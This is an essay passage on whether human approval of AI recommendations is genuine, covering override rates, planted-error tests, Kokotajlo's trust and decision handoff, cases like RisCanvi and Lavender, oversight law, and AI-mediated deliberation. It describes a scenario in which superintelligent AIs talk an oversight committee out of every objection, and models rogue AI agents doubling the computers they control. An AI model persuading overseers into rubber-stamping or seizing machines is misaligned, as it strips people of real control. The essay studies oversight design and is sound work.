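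The override rate becomes informative once somebody knows roughly how often the AI is wrong. Correcting an error requires an override, so if the override rate is o and the AI's error rate is e, reviewers catch at most o/e of the errors. Here the ceiling is 2% divided by 5%, or 40%. The careful reviewer caught 36% of the errors, and the careless one caught 2%.

The most direct way to measure how many errors a reviewer stops is to mix in recommendations known to be wrong and count how many get caught. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A small number of planted errors can be enough, because a reviewer who catches 14% of errors would miss 20 in a row only about one time in twenty. Twenty straight misses are therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 14%. The planted errors have to resemble the mistakes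 the AI really makes, and somebody has to keep a list of them so that none takes effect. The test also gives reviewers practice at spotting errors, which they get little of when the AI is very accurate.

Time per case is easier to record, but it can only identify approvals that were too quick to be genuine. An official who approves a forty-page order in thirty seconds has not read it, but one who takes an hour may have been doing something else.

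Written reasons can be better evidence of genuine approval if an auditor checks them for something that was not in the AI's brief, such as a call to a hospital pharmacist. But AI can write the reasons too, so an auditor might learn more by asking the approver in person, a week later, what the order's main drawback was. Institutions should ask for reasons for approvals as well as rejections, because otherwise approving is less work.

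### Trust handoff and decision handoff

In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposed distinguishing trust handoff from decision handoff, which people tend to treat as the same thing. Trust handoff means putting AI systems in a position where they could do you serious harm if they tried, so you depend on them not to try. Decision handoff happens when a minister signs whatever option is listed first or openly lets AI decide.

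People who program with AI already hand over trust and decisions on a small scale. They hand over trust when they let an AI write most of a program and lack the skill to find a security hole hidden in it, and decisions when they accept every design suggestion with a keystroke. Either can happen without the other. A minister who carefully weighs four options but cannot check the estimates of deaths behind them has handed over trust and kept the decision. Kokotajlo compares the opposite case to a board choosing a chief executive. The board may not want an honest, obedient candidate running things if the candidate's attitude to risk differs from its own.

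His example of large-scale decision handoff comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote. By July 2028 in that story, a human Oversight Committee formally commands a huge number of superintelligent AIs. The AIs negotiate and implement a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee doesn't object. Each time it objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why it was mistaken and the members were persuaded, so they had only lost time by objecting.

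The members may have been right to change their minds every time. Whether their approval is genuine depends on whether an equally patient explanation of a bad treaty would also have persuaded them, and the experiments on persuasive chatbots give little reason for confidence that they would have resisted it. The committee could test this by having the AI argue for a mix of proposals, including some it rates as poor, without telling the members which are which. If they accept the poor ones about as often as the good ones, their discussions do not protect against bad proposals.

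Some readers found the two terms vague. One asked what it would mean to automate an economy without either kind of handoff. Any company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, and its shareholders spend little time watching them, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust, because so many incentives hold the employees back. This reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and whether one AI or many competing ones hold power. Kokotajlo thought the terms were testable but agreed that it would help if they were easier to measure.

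Researchers can measure the degree of decision handoff by planting errors in recommendations and recording what share of the bad ones people stop, from all to none. Trust handoff is harder to measure because it concerns what an AI could do but has not done.

Another reader suggested a third kind, "epistemic handoff". A president may make every decision personally and still base all of them on one AI's briefings, which begins to look like a hidden form of decision handoff. Suppose the briefing on the antibiotic shortage overstates how much of the foreign drug is available. Even a minister with excellent judgment will then wrongly choose to import. A test that plants errors only in the recommendation would miss this weakness, so some errors should go into the facts. A source of facts other than the AI protects the minister.

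### Job centres in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. About 2% fell into the first, 65% into the second and 33% into the third, according to HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018). The profile determined what help people could apply for, and those in the third could get hardly any. The software calculated a score from 24 pieces of information, and a counsellor could change the resulting profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

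Several parts of the job discouraged counsellors from changing a profile. They had to type a justification for each change, beneath an on-screen warning that the system recorded every one. In 2015, 69% of the interviews lasted four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds a question. Each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average in 2014. A counsellor who profiled that many people and changed profiles at the national rate would have changed one or two, which fits the finding that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Nobody seems to have measured how many profiles were wrong. If 5% were, counsellors corrected at most about 12% of the wrong profiles.

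But the override rate doesn't reflect most of what counsellors decided, because they also chose the answers that went into the software. Unemployed people never saw the list of possible answers. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills for those whose problem was hygiene. Other counsellors made sure that homeless people were placed in the third profile whatever their score. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) found that many staff treated the computer as the final decision maker, while some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person wanted.

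So the 0.58% could mean that staff used too little judgment, or that they used a good deal of it where nobody could review it. The second would be no better for the unemployed, who had no right of appeal. An official evaluation found that 44% of staff considered the tool useless in their everyday work. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the tool in 2018, and the government dropped it a year later.

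### Prisons in Catalonia

Since 2009, Catalan prisons have used a system called RisCanvi to rate inmates' risk of reoffending, among other outcomes, as high, medium or low. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes how staff base assessments on these levels and send them to the judges who decide on parole. About a hundred staff validate the results. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the justice official Jordi Camps said that the validators' decision matched the algorithm's in 95% of cases, "if not more". The magazine Telos cites a count reported in the newspaper La Vanguardia, which found that staff had contradicted RisCanvi in 3.2% of 89,638 uses.

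Skill alone cannot explain that much agreement. Two people who judge a yes-or-no question independently, and are each right 90% of the time, agree 82% of the time. To agree in 96.8% of cases, each would have to be right more than 98% of the time, and nobody predicts crime that well. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan authorities, found that the full version of RisCanvi ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The validators, who work from the same file as the algorithm and see its answer, are evidently not making a separate prediction.

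That need not make the decisions worse. Castillo Ocaranza, who co-wrote the 2026 study, says that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, a validator who always deferred to it would have little effect on the quality of the decisions, good or bad.

It is also harder here to say what a wrong recommendation is. Dribia found that the full version had rated only 19% of later reoffenders as high risk. But a medium-risk inmate who reoffends does not prove the rating wrong, just as rain does not disprove a forecast that gave it a 30% chance. A test with planted errors would have to put a fault in the file, such as another inmate's disciplinary record, and check whether the validator noticed. There is no sign that anyone has tried this. Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose company Eticas also audited RisCanvi, said there was "no measurement" of how staff handle its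 suggestions (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*). The count of contradictions does not show how well they handle them, because it does not separate improvements from mistakes.

Officials may follow an algorithm as much to avoid blame as because they trust it. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that an official who departs from the algorithm and is wrong takes the blame alone, while one who makes the same mistake by following it can point to the statistical margin of error. He discusses RisCanvi together with VioGén, which the Spanish police use to estimate the danger to women who report a violent partner. Officers changed about 5% of VioGén's ratings. They could only raise a rating, and had to write an extra report to do so. The article is polemical and doesn't measure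 officials' motives, but the incentive it describes would affect even officials who have little faith in the software.

### Lavender

The gravest case, and the least certain, is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported on it in April 2024. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people at one point, according to Fortune (2024). Intelligence officers knew that it was right only about 90% of the time. They said they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that it belonged to a man. One officer, quoted by Common Dreams from the report, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had no value as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

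The army disputes this. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2024), it said its systems are "merely tools for analysts" and its orders require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's output reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

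One person spending 20 seconds on each name could clear 37,000 names in about 26 working days, while at an hour each the job would take 20 analysts most of a year. If the 90% accuracy rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman who had been using a militant's telephone, but it would let through every man whom Lavender had wrongly identified. If the officers' account is accurate, the check was therefore a rubber stamp for the most important kind of error.

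If Kahn and colleagues are right, people decided once, when they set the threshold. Accepting one wrong name in ten is a human judgment for which a commander can be held responsible, but it is not a judgment about any particular man. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a commander can set a threshold and junior officers can then hurry through the list it produces. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender's output could have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate every name. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that if reviews were as hurried as reported, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers were likely causes alongside automation bias.

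### What the law asks of the person who approves

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The Act as passed in 2024 applied this requirement to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. The high-risk list includes predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but mostly doesn't cover drafting options for a minister.

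Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do and does not set a share of errors they must catch. A system can comply even if nobody has ever pressed its stop button. Martínez Cristóbal objects that the article assumes an official with the time to study each file, the skill to interpret probabilities, and enough backing to contradict software that cost millions. He argues that without these, the official's signature mainly protects the institution.

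The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could say its employee had made the decision, the agency could say the bank had, and the applicant would have no protection.

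This comes close to a legal definition of decision handoff, since it depends on what the human does with the score rather than on who formally decides. It covers only decisions about individuals, so an order to import antibiotics falls outside it, and a separate EU directive governs the use of personal data in prisons. It is also not a test of rubber-stamping, because a bank that follows an excellent score 99% of the time and catches most of the score's mistakes still draws strongly on it.

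American administrative law has the oldest of these standards. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their prices without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", by which it meant that the person deciding must consider the evidence. Assistants could take, sift and analyse it first.

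When the case returned in 1938, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record to get its drift, read the briefs and talked to his staff. The court accepted that as enough consideration, though it struck down his order for other reasons. In 1941 it added that courts should not normally question officials about how they reached their decisions. A Secretary who reads an AI's summary of the record today could probably satisfy *Morgan*, and courts would seldom discover one who signed without reading it. Of the three principles, this one comes closest to requiring genuine approval, but American courts have made it very hard to enforce.

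### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they cause unintended harm. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting the algorithm's errors, yet the promise of oversight lets agencies adopt flawed or controversial algorithms that the public might otherwise reject, and then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

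The first step is too general. The West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they could check quickly, but nobody can quickly check a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend within five years.

A defender of RisCanvi could also answer that a flawed tool should be compared with the people it assists, not with perfection. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped design it, told Desmarais that it reduces mistakes in releasing inmates, and the comparison with human experts suggests it is at least no worse than they are. This is a fair defence of the tool, but it doesn't justify the validators' role, because if the tool is good enough to use without them, their approval adds only reassurance.

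Abolishing the requirement for human review would not help by itself either. An agency that kept its algorithm but removed the reviewers would miss whatever errors they had been catching, and affected citizens would lose the one person they can speak to. Green instead wants agencies to provide evidence, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to seek the public's approval.

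An institution that needs to be fast can test in advance which errors its officials catch. The testing takes months, but the institution can do it in a quiet year without delaying its response to a real emergency. For example, a health ministry could plant errors in AI-drafted plans for a mock shortage. If its officials caught wrong doses but overlooked omitted hospitals, the ministry could assign somebody to check for omitted hospitals.

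### An approver who has to pass a quiz

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a stricter kind of approval in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He assumed that AI does what people intend but still saw a danger, because companies, armies and governments that let AI decide would work much faster than those that did not. Under his proposal, the AI itself would enforce a requirement for human approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or the dismissal of an employee. The human would have to understand the reasons for the action and its drawbacks and benefits, not just press "Okay". The AI might first have to teach them the background and quiz them on it.

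Schulman said work on this can begin now, because an assistant that asks before it spends money or gives away a password also protects its user against fraud. But he called the idea deeply flawed. He expected strong pressure to drop it because it slows things down, and he worried even more that regulators would use it to keep AI out of work it should be doing. He noted that New York's subway trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for it.

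The quiz has another weakness when the AI writes the briefing. An approver can answer every question correctly after learning only the AI's side of the case. If the briefing overstates the stock of the foreign drug, the minister will pass the quiz by repeating the wrong figure. Someone else could set the questions, or a rival adviser could supply the strongest objection for the approver to explain. Either change would make the approval better informed but slower.

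How much this slows an institution depends on which decisions count as consequential. For a minister with one import order to sign and six weeks of stock, 45 minutes of teaching and questions hardly matter. An agency whose AI proposes 200 consequential actions a day would need 150 hours of approval, or about 19 people working on nothing else. If it raised the threshold until only ten a day qualified, one person could manage, but the AI would settle the other 190 alone. If the threshold is a sum of money, a purchase just above it may also be split into two just below it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect most leaders to err in the other direction, keeping a human in the loop on decisions long after the human mostly causes delay. An agency under that kind of pressure could keep the rule and recover its speed simply by making the quiz easier.

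## What deliberation does beyond choosing

Schulman's quiz would show that an approver understands a proposed action, but the approver could still only accept or refuse it. Deliberation means weighing reasons together, which can change the participants' minds and aims and lead them to options that nobody had proposed.

Voting differs from deliberation because it counts preferences as they stand. In a consultation, people send their views to officials but seldom hear one another. A minister who reads a brief carefully also weighs reasons, but alone, with nobody to point out errors.

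### An hour in the ministry

Suppose that on Tuesday morning the health minister has the AI's four options for the antibiotic shortage. The minister can pick one in ten minutes, or first spend an hour discussing them with a hospital pharmacist, the head of a rural hospital group and a treasury official.

The pharmacist mentions that since the last shortage, wards have kept boxes of the drug in cupboards and left them off the stock records. That suggests a fifth option: promising hospitals that nobody will be punished for declaring hidden stock. The AI could not have found the hidden boxes in the records, however good it was. It might have learned about them by interviewing pharmacists, if they were willing to admit this to a system that keeps a log.

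The hour of deliberation may also change what the minister wants. The ministry asked the AI to keep deaths low within a budget. The head of the rural group describes patients who would have to travel four hours for each dose, and the minister realises that distance matters too. Choosing from the list would not have revealed this, because the scores did not account for distance. This benefit is the easiest to keep without a meeting, since the AI can ask the minister about hard cases before it scores the options.

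Discussion also forces people to give reasons. The minister may favour converting a domestic factory because it is in their constituency. In the meeting, the treasury official asks why the ministry should pay three times as much, and the minister needs an answer that the others can accept. If the minister only picks from the list, the AI's paragraph on security of supply can serve as the official reason, and nobody learns the real one. AI makes this easier because it can write a respectable justification for any option.

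Rationing will leave some hospitals with less than they asked for, and the plan works only if they comply. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about their dealings with the police and the courts. He found that their acceptance of an outcome depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure was fair, including whether they had been able to state their case. A rural hospital that nobody consulted is more likely to hoard, so skipping the hour of deliberation could make the decision cycle longer.

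Finally, the meeting trains people who may be checking the AI's list in ten years. A junior official who sits in learns what the treasury objects to and which of the pharmacist's remarks turned out to matter.

### Judging work that nobody does any more

In the 2026 debate about handing decisions to AI, some people argued that the most important loss is the training people get from making decisions themselves. People can judge difficult work because they have done similar work. Reviewing a list of options exercises judgment about somebody else's solution, but not the ability to come up with options, rank them, decide under pressure and see the decision through. Institutions also tend to hand over the hardest and most expensive decisions first, and those taught people the most. Reviews can sound competent long after the reviewers have lost the ability to do the work, and if the AI performs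 well, nothing exposes the loss. An institution that later wanted to take its decisions back might no longer have people who could make them.

People can often judge things they can't do if they can try the result. A diner who can't cook can still taste that a soup is too salty. A minister, however, has to judge a drug policy before anyone has tried it. Few ministers have run a hospital, and they rely on senior officials who once did the drafting and calculations themselves, so the skill most at risk is in the civil service.

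There is some recent evidence of skill loss in other kinds of work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop.

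People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In research that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The assistant did not make the programmers significantly faster.

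Neither study is much evidence about ministries. A doctor who does several colonoscopies a day keeps practising one skill, and researchers can count the growths the doctor finds. A ministry makes few decisions of any one kind, and a bad one may not show for years. The law professor Ryan Calo warned in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) that legislators may never learn to write laws if they depend on AI, but that is a forecast. If officials normally draft for ten years before reviewing other people's drafts, the full effect on reviewers would not be visible until the late 2030s.

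The precaution causes fairly little delay. An office that produces 200 drafts a year could write ten of them without AI, choosing files that have no deadline. In the 500-day example, drafting by hand takes 54 days longer than drafting with AI that is ten times faster, so each of those ten files would come out about two months later. The other 190 would not be delayed.

### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

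Officials see the AI's list, but the people who have to obey the decision usually don't. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that this can make even a good decision less legitimate. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He intends the word to be neutral and doesn't mean that machines seize power.

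Danaher argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it. He concludes that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it leaves less room for both. He models this argument on David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if experts would decide better, the people who live under their decisions are owed reasons they can follow.

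Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. Its software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The system wastes less space, and everyone understands its purpose, but no worker can find anything without the software. Danaher thinks public decisions could go the same way, moving from systems that are easy to follow to ones that nobody can follow. He rejects the reply that citizens need only know roughly what a system is for. He argues that people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the state's decisions if it is to treat them as moral equals when it coerces them.

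Danaher also doubts that human review would solve the problem. Some systems are too complex for any reviewer to understand. Where experts can understand them, ordinary citizens would have to trust the experts, which brings back rule by those who know best. Giving everybody a personal AI to explain the government's AI might not help either. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. The successful players deferred to it, and Danaher fears that citizens would defer to their AI assistants in the same way.

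He still doesn't recommend resistance, because algorithms can be useful. They can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and a carefully built system might be less prejudiced than an official. He sees a trade-off between better results and public participation, and doesn't think anyone has a satisfactory way to keep both.

Danaher was writing about software that finds patterns in huge datasets, and his second premise applies unevenly to AI that drafts and recommends. A citizen can read an import order written by AI as easily as one written by a lawyer. The ranking that put importing first is much closer to the warehouse. The AI can explain the ranking clearly, but the explanation may not describe what produced the scores. The ministry could answer much of the objection by publishing the weights and the discarded options with the order. Citizens could then ask why a day of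 delay counted for so little, though they usually can't question a minister's private conversation with advisers in that much detail.

Danaher admits that citizens already depend on experts to explain most public decisions, but he regards this as a compromise to improve on rather than an acceptable standard.

### How much deliberation there is to lose

Lawmakers already rely on others to draft many bills, which is relevant to fears about deliberation in parliaments. Legal experts told NPR that staff often write the text and that lawmakers sometimes adopt lobbyists' drafts with few changes. "A lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns," Calo told Transformer, adding that AI might be an improvement on some of them. More senior people then check the drafts.

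Members also vote on texts they haven't read. In May 2025 the US House passed a tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said in June that she hadn't known about a section that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. She said she would have voted no if she had known, and a no vote from her would have defeated the bill. The section was two pages of a very long text, and an AI system asked to list the surprising provisions would very probably have found it in a minute.

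AI can supply something that deliberation needs. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, told Transformer that members there have no offices or paid staff. She uses AI to summarise bills for colleagues whose support she wants, and to compare her drafts with other states' laws. After one comparison turned up a Californian privacy law, she asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had worked on such laws, and then introduced a bill based on California's. Without the AI, her conversation with the foundation would probably not have happened.

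Priestley checks the AI's proposals with another person. She thinks legislators are especially vulnerable to a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, because they often want evidence for something they have already decided to pass. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that legislators who rely too much on AI may stop probing and questioning problems themselves.

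AI can free up time for argument, but a legislature need not use it that way. A committee that saves ten hours on reading could hold another hearing or pass three more bills. Workload pressure can favor output over discussion. In the House drafting office, overwork has already cut into the sessions in which attorneys and staff draft together.

### The Habermas Machine

AI might also run part of the deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 5,734 people in Britain. Its system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

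Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model then wrote many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the winning statements. The members ranked these, and each wrote a criticism of the favourite. The system then produced revised statements, which the members also ranked. A round took about 15 minutes.

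To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each a mediator, with a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were members of the public, not professionals, and they did not get a round of criticism.

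Most importantly, Tessler and colleagues found that people's views moved closer together, with agreement rising by about eight points on average. They measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side and the share on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a group split four to one scores 60. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average gain is roughly one such change in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

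Agreement did not rise among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without the machine, so the mediated statements had an effect that reading alone did not. The comparison doesn't show that the machine does better than conversation, because the people in the comparison groups never talked to each other either. There was some sign that agreement rose in much the same way when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation and not from AI.

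Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the system's first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the statements did not simply reflect the majority view. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

In April and May 2023 Tessler and colleagues held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not move. The assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that such assemblies usually include, and the machine does not check facts, so participants can end up agreeing on a mistake.

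The system used a model from 2022, and current models should write better statements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports much speculation but relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. The experiment did little for that side, since participants wrote to a machine and never met.

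In the ministry, the minister could use such a system to learn within an afternoon what 200 hospital managers would accept, and it would probably bring out their aims well. Managers who saw their criticisms taken up might also comply more readily. But the machine searches for the statement that people will most endorse, and a group can fully endorse "patients in every region deserve fair access" while still disagreeing about which hospital gets the last hundred vials. The hidden boxes would come up only if a manager chose to write about them. Managers also wouldn't have to defend their reasons to each other, because their criticisms go to the machine.

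Larger groups have used simpler tools. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's proposals online, and AI from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. But people could vote on an idea without hearing any argument for it, so the exercise was closer to a very good consultation than to deliberation.

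### A line in California's constitution

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," she told NPR. The amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then the approval of voters. Krell chose this route partly because she hopes for a public debate.

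The amendment would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it, but it would not ban AI from drafting. Krell says members could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and she considers it very helpful for that. She did not explain who would determine whether AI had replaced human decision-making, or how, and Calo said such a ban needs to specify exactly what is off limits, and for whom.

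Several legislators have been open about using AI. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in Arizona, used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. Clyde Vanel, a Democrat in New York, used an AI model in 2023 to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. Both cases would probably pass Krell's test, since a human chose the subject and took responsibility for the text.

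A harder case is a member who asks an AI model for ideas, introduces the first one and reads only the summary. Formally, a human decided, so a court could strike the law down only by finding that the member's approval was a rubber stamp, and American courts already avoid asking officials how they made up their minds. The rule would also treat similar failures differently. A bill that a member copied from a lobbyist without thinking about it would stand, while opponents of a bill that a member had worked on for months with AI could challenge it in court.

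The amendment does respond to a feeling among voters. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, drew a public backlash when he cited Google's Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. Coglianese summed up the reaction as "We elected a president, not an algorithm", and thinks many Americans would feel the same. He also thinks AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking, a benefit that people who find its use distasteful may overlook.

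### Comments that nobody wrote

AI can also affect deliberation through public comments. In June 2025 the board of the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region rejected a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 emails against it, apparently generated with AI. An ordinary agenda item draws a handful of comments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes a Los Angeles Times report that staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and at least three said they had not written the emails and knew nothing about them. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote.

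California responded with a law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may take part in public meetings, request records or comment on regulations. It bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they send about as many as a person ordinarily would.

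The useful part of the law is the ban on impersonation, which the committee proposed adding in June. The emails to the air quality agency carried people's names, so a rule that AI is not a person would not have excluded them. The law also lets agencies use the AI detection tools that California requires large AI companies to provide, but the committee says those tools are for audio, images and video, while most public comments are text. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they said it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud.

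The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, worries most about small towns. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, he described a town of fewer than 10,000 people getting 20,000 or 50,000 comments two days before a meeting, with three or four of them from real residents. Calo fears that agencies will then start ignoring comments altogether.

Officials can now manage the reading with a sorting tool like Britain's Consult, and organised campaigns long predate AI. The damage from mass comments depends on how officials use them. If a board counts comments as votes, whoever sends the most wins. If it treats them as a source of reasons, 20,000 emails making the same point add one reason, and a single letter from someone who repairs boilers may add another. Sorting by reason would therefore limit the effect of mass copies, though AI could also invent 20,000 different reasons and make staff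 check each one. Sorting by reason helps elected boards less, because their members also want to know how many voters are angry.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect advanced AI to transform how citizens give governments feedback, and recommend new models of participation. Choosing a few hundred residents by lot, as the British experiment did, is one model that mass emails can't overwhelm.

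### Which delays contain thought

Delay is a safeguard only when somebody who could still change the decision can learn something during it, which is not the case when a draft sits unread in an in-tray. In the 40 days between the House vote of May 2025 and the Senate's vote on the section about state AI laws, the text was public, critics explained it, and Greene found out what she had voted for. The senators then removed the section by 99 votes to 1.

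The illustrative 500-day rule contains both kinds. The table is based on the earlier assumption that drafts spend 72 of the 180 days of clearance and central review in a queue.

| Part of the cycle | Days | What happens in it | Does faster AI drafting remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, drafting and reading comments | 240 | Officials work through the problem, along with much routine labour | Mostly |
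| Open comment period | 60 | Outsiders look for what officials missed | No |
| Reading and argument in clearance and central review | 108 | Other offices object and bargain | No |
| Queues in those offices | 72 | Nothing | No |
| Waiting for a signature | 20 | Almost nothing | No |

About 92 of the 500 days are empty, and AI drafting doesn't remove any of them. It removes labour, including some that helped officials work out what they thought. A lawyer who has to write a childcare bill by hand, for example, discovers that nobody has chosen between a credit and a grant. Much of the 240 days of labour is formatting, citations and arithmetic that nobody will miss, but an institution that speeds up only the labour will still have its queues and will lose some of the thinking that came with drafting.

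A government that wants speed without that loss could first cut the queues, then protect time for deliberation by law. California already does this in part. Since 2016 its constitution has required a bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before a chamber passes it, unless the governor declares that an emergency requires a faster vote. The rule applies whether a member, a lobbyist or a chatbot wrote the bill. AI that can find unusual clauses in a long bill makes those three days much more useful to a part-time legislator than they were in 2016, provided that the legislator then argues about the clauses with someone else.

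## Can supported institutions keep pace with unified AI agents?

California's 72-hour wait before a vote costs little when the other side is a lobbyist. It could cost a great deal if the other side were a group of AI agents able to act the same afternoon. Fear of such agents prompted the safety case for AI-drafted options, and that case rests on five premises:

1. Slow decisions put human institutions at a real disadvantage against unified AI agents.
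2. AI support removes much of the delay.
3. The agents do not gain as much speed from AI as the institutions do.
4. The human step that remains is short enough.
5. That step is still a real choice.

If all five hold, people with aligned AI can keep up and still make the decisions themselves.

### Growing threats and opponents that react

Suppose a group of rogue AI agents is taking over computers, and the number it controls doubles every 100 days. If an institution takes 500 days to respond, as in the illustrative rule, the group will have doubled five times and reached 32 times its starting size. With AI that works ten times faster, the institution responds in 284 days, when the group is about 7 times its starting size. Cutting the response time by 43% therefore means the institution faces a group less than a quarter as large.

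The table shows how much the threat grows before the institution responds, for three doubling times. The last column uses the 164-day version, in which stages overlap and AI also helps people check drafts.

| The threat doubles every | 500-day cycle | 284-day cycle | 164-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 2.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 days | 32 times | 7 times | 3 times |
| 30 days | about 100,000 times | about 700 times | 44 times |

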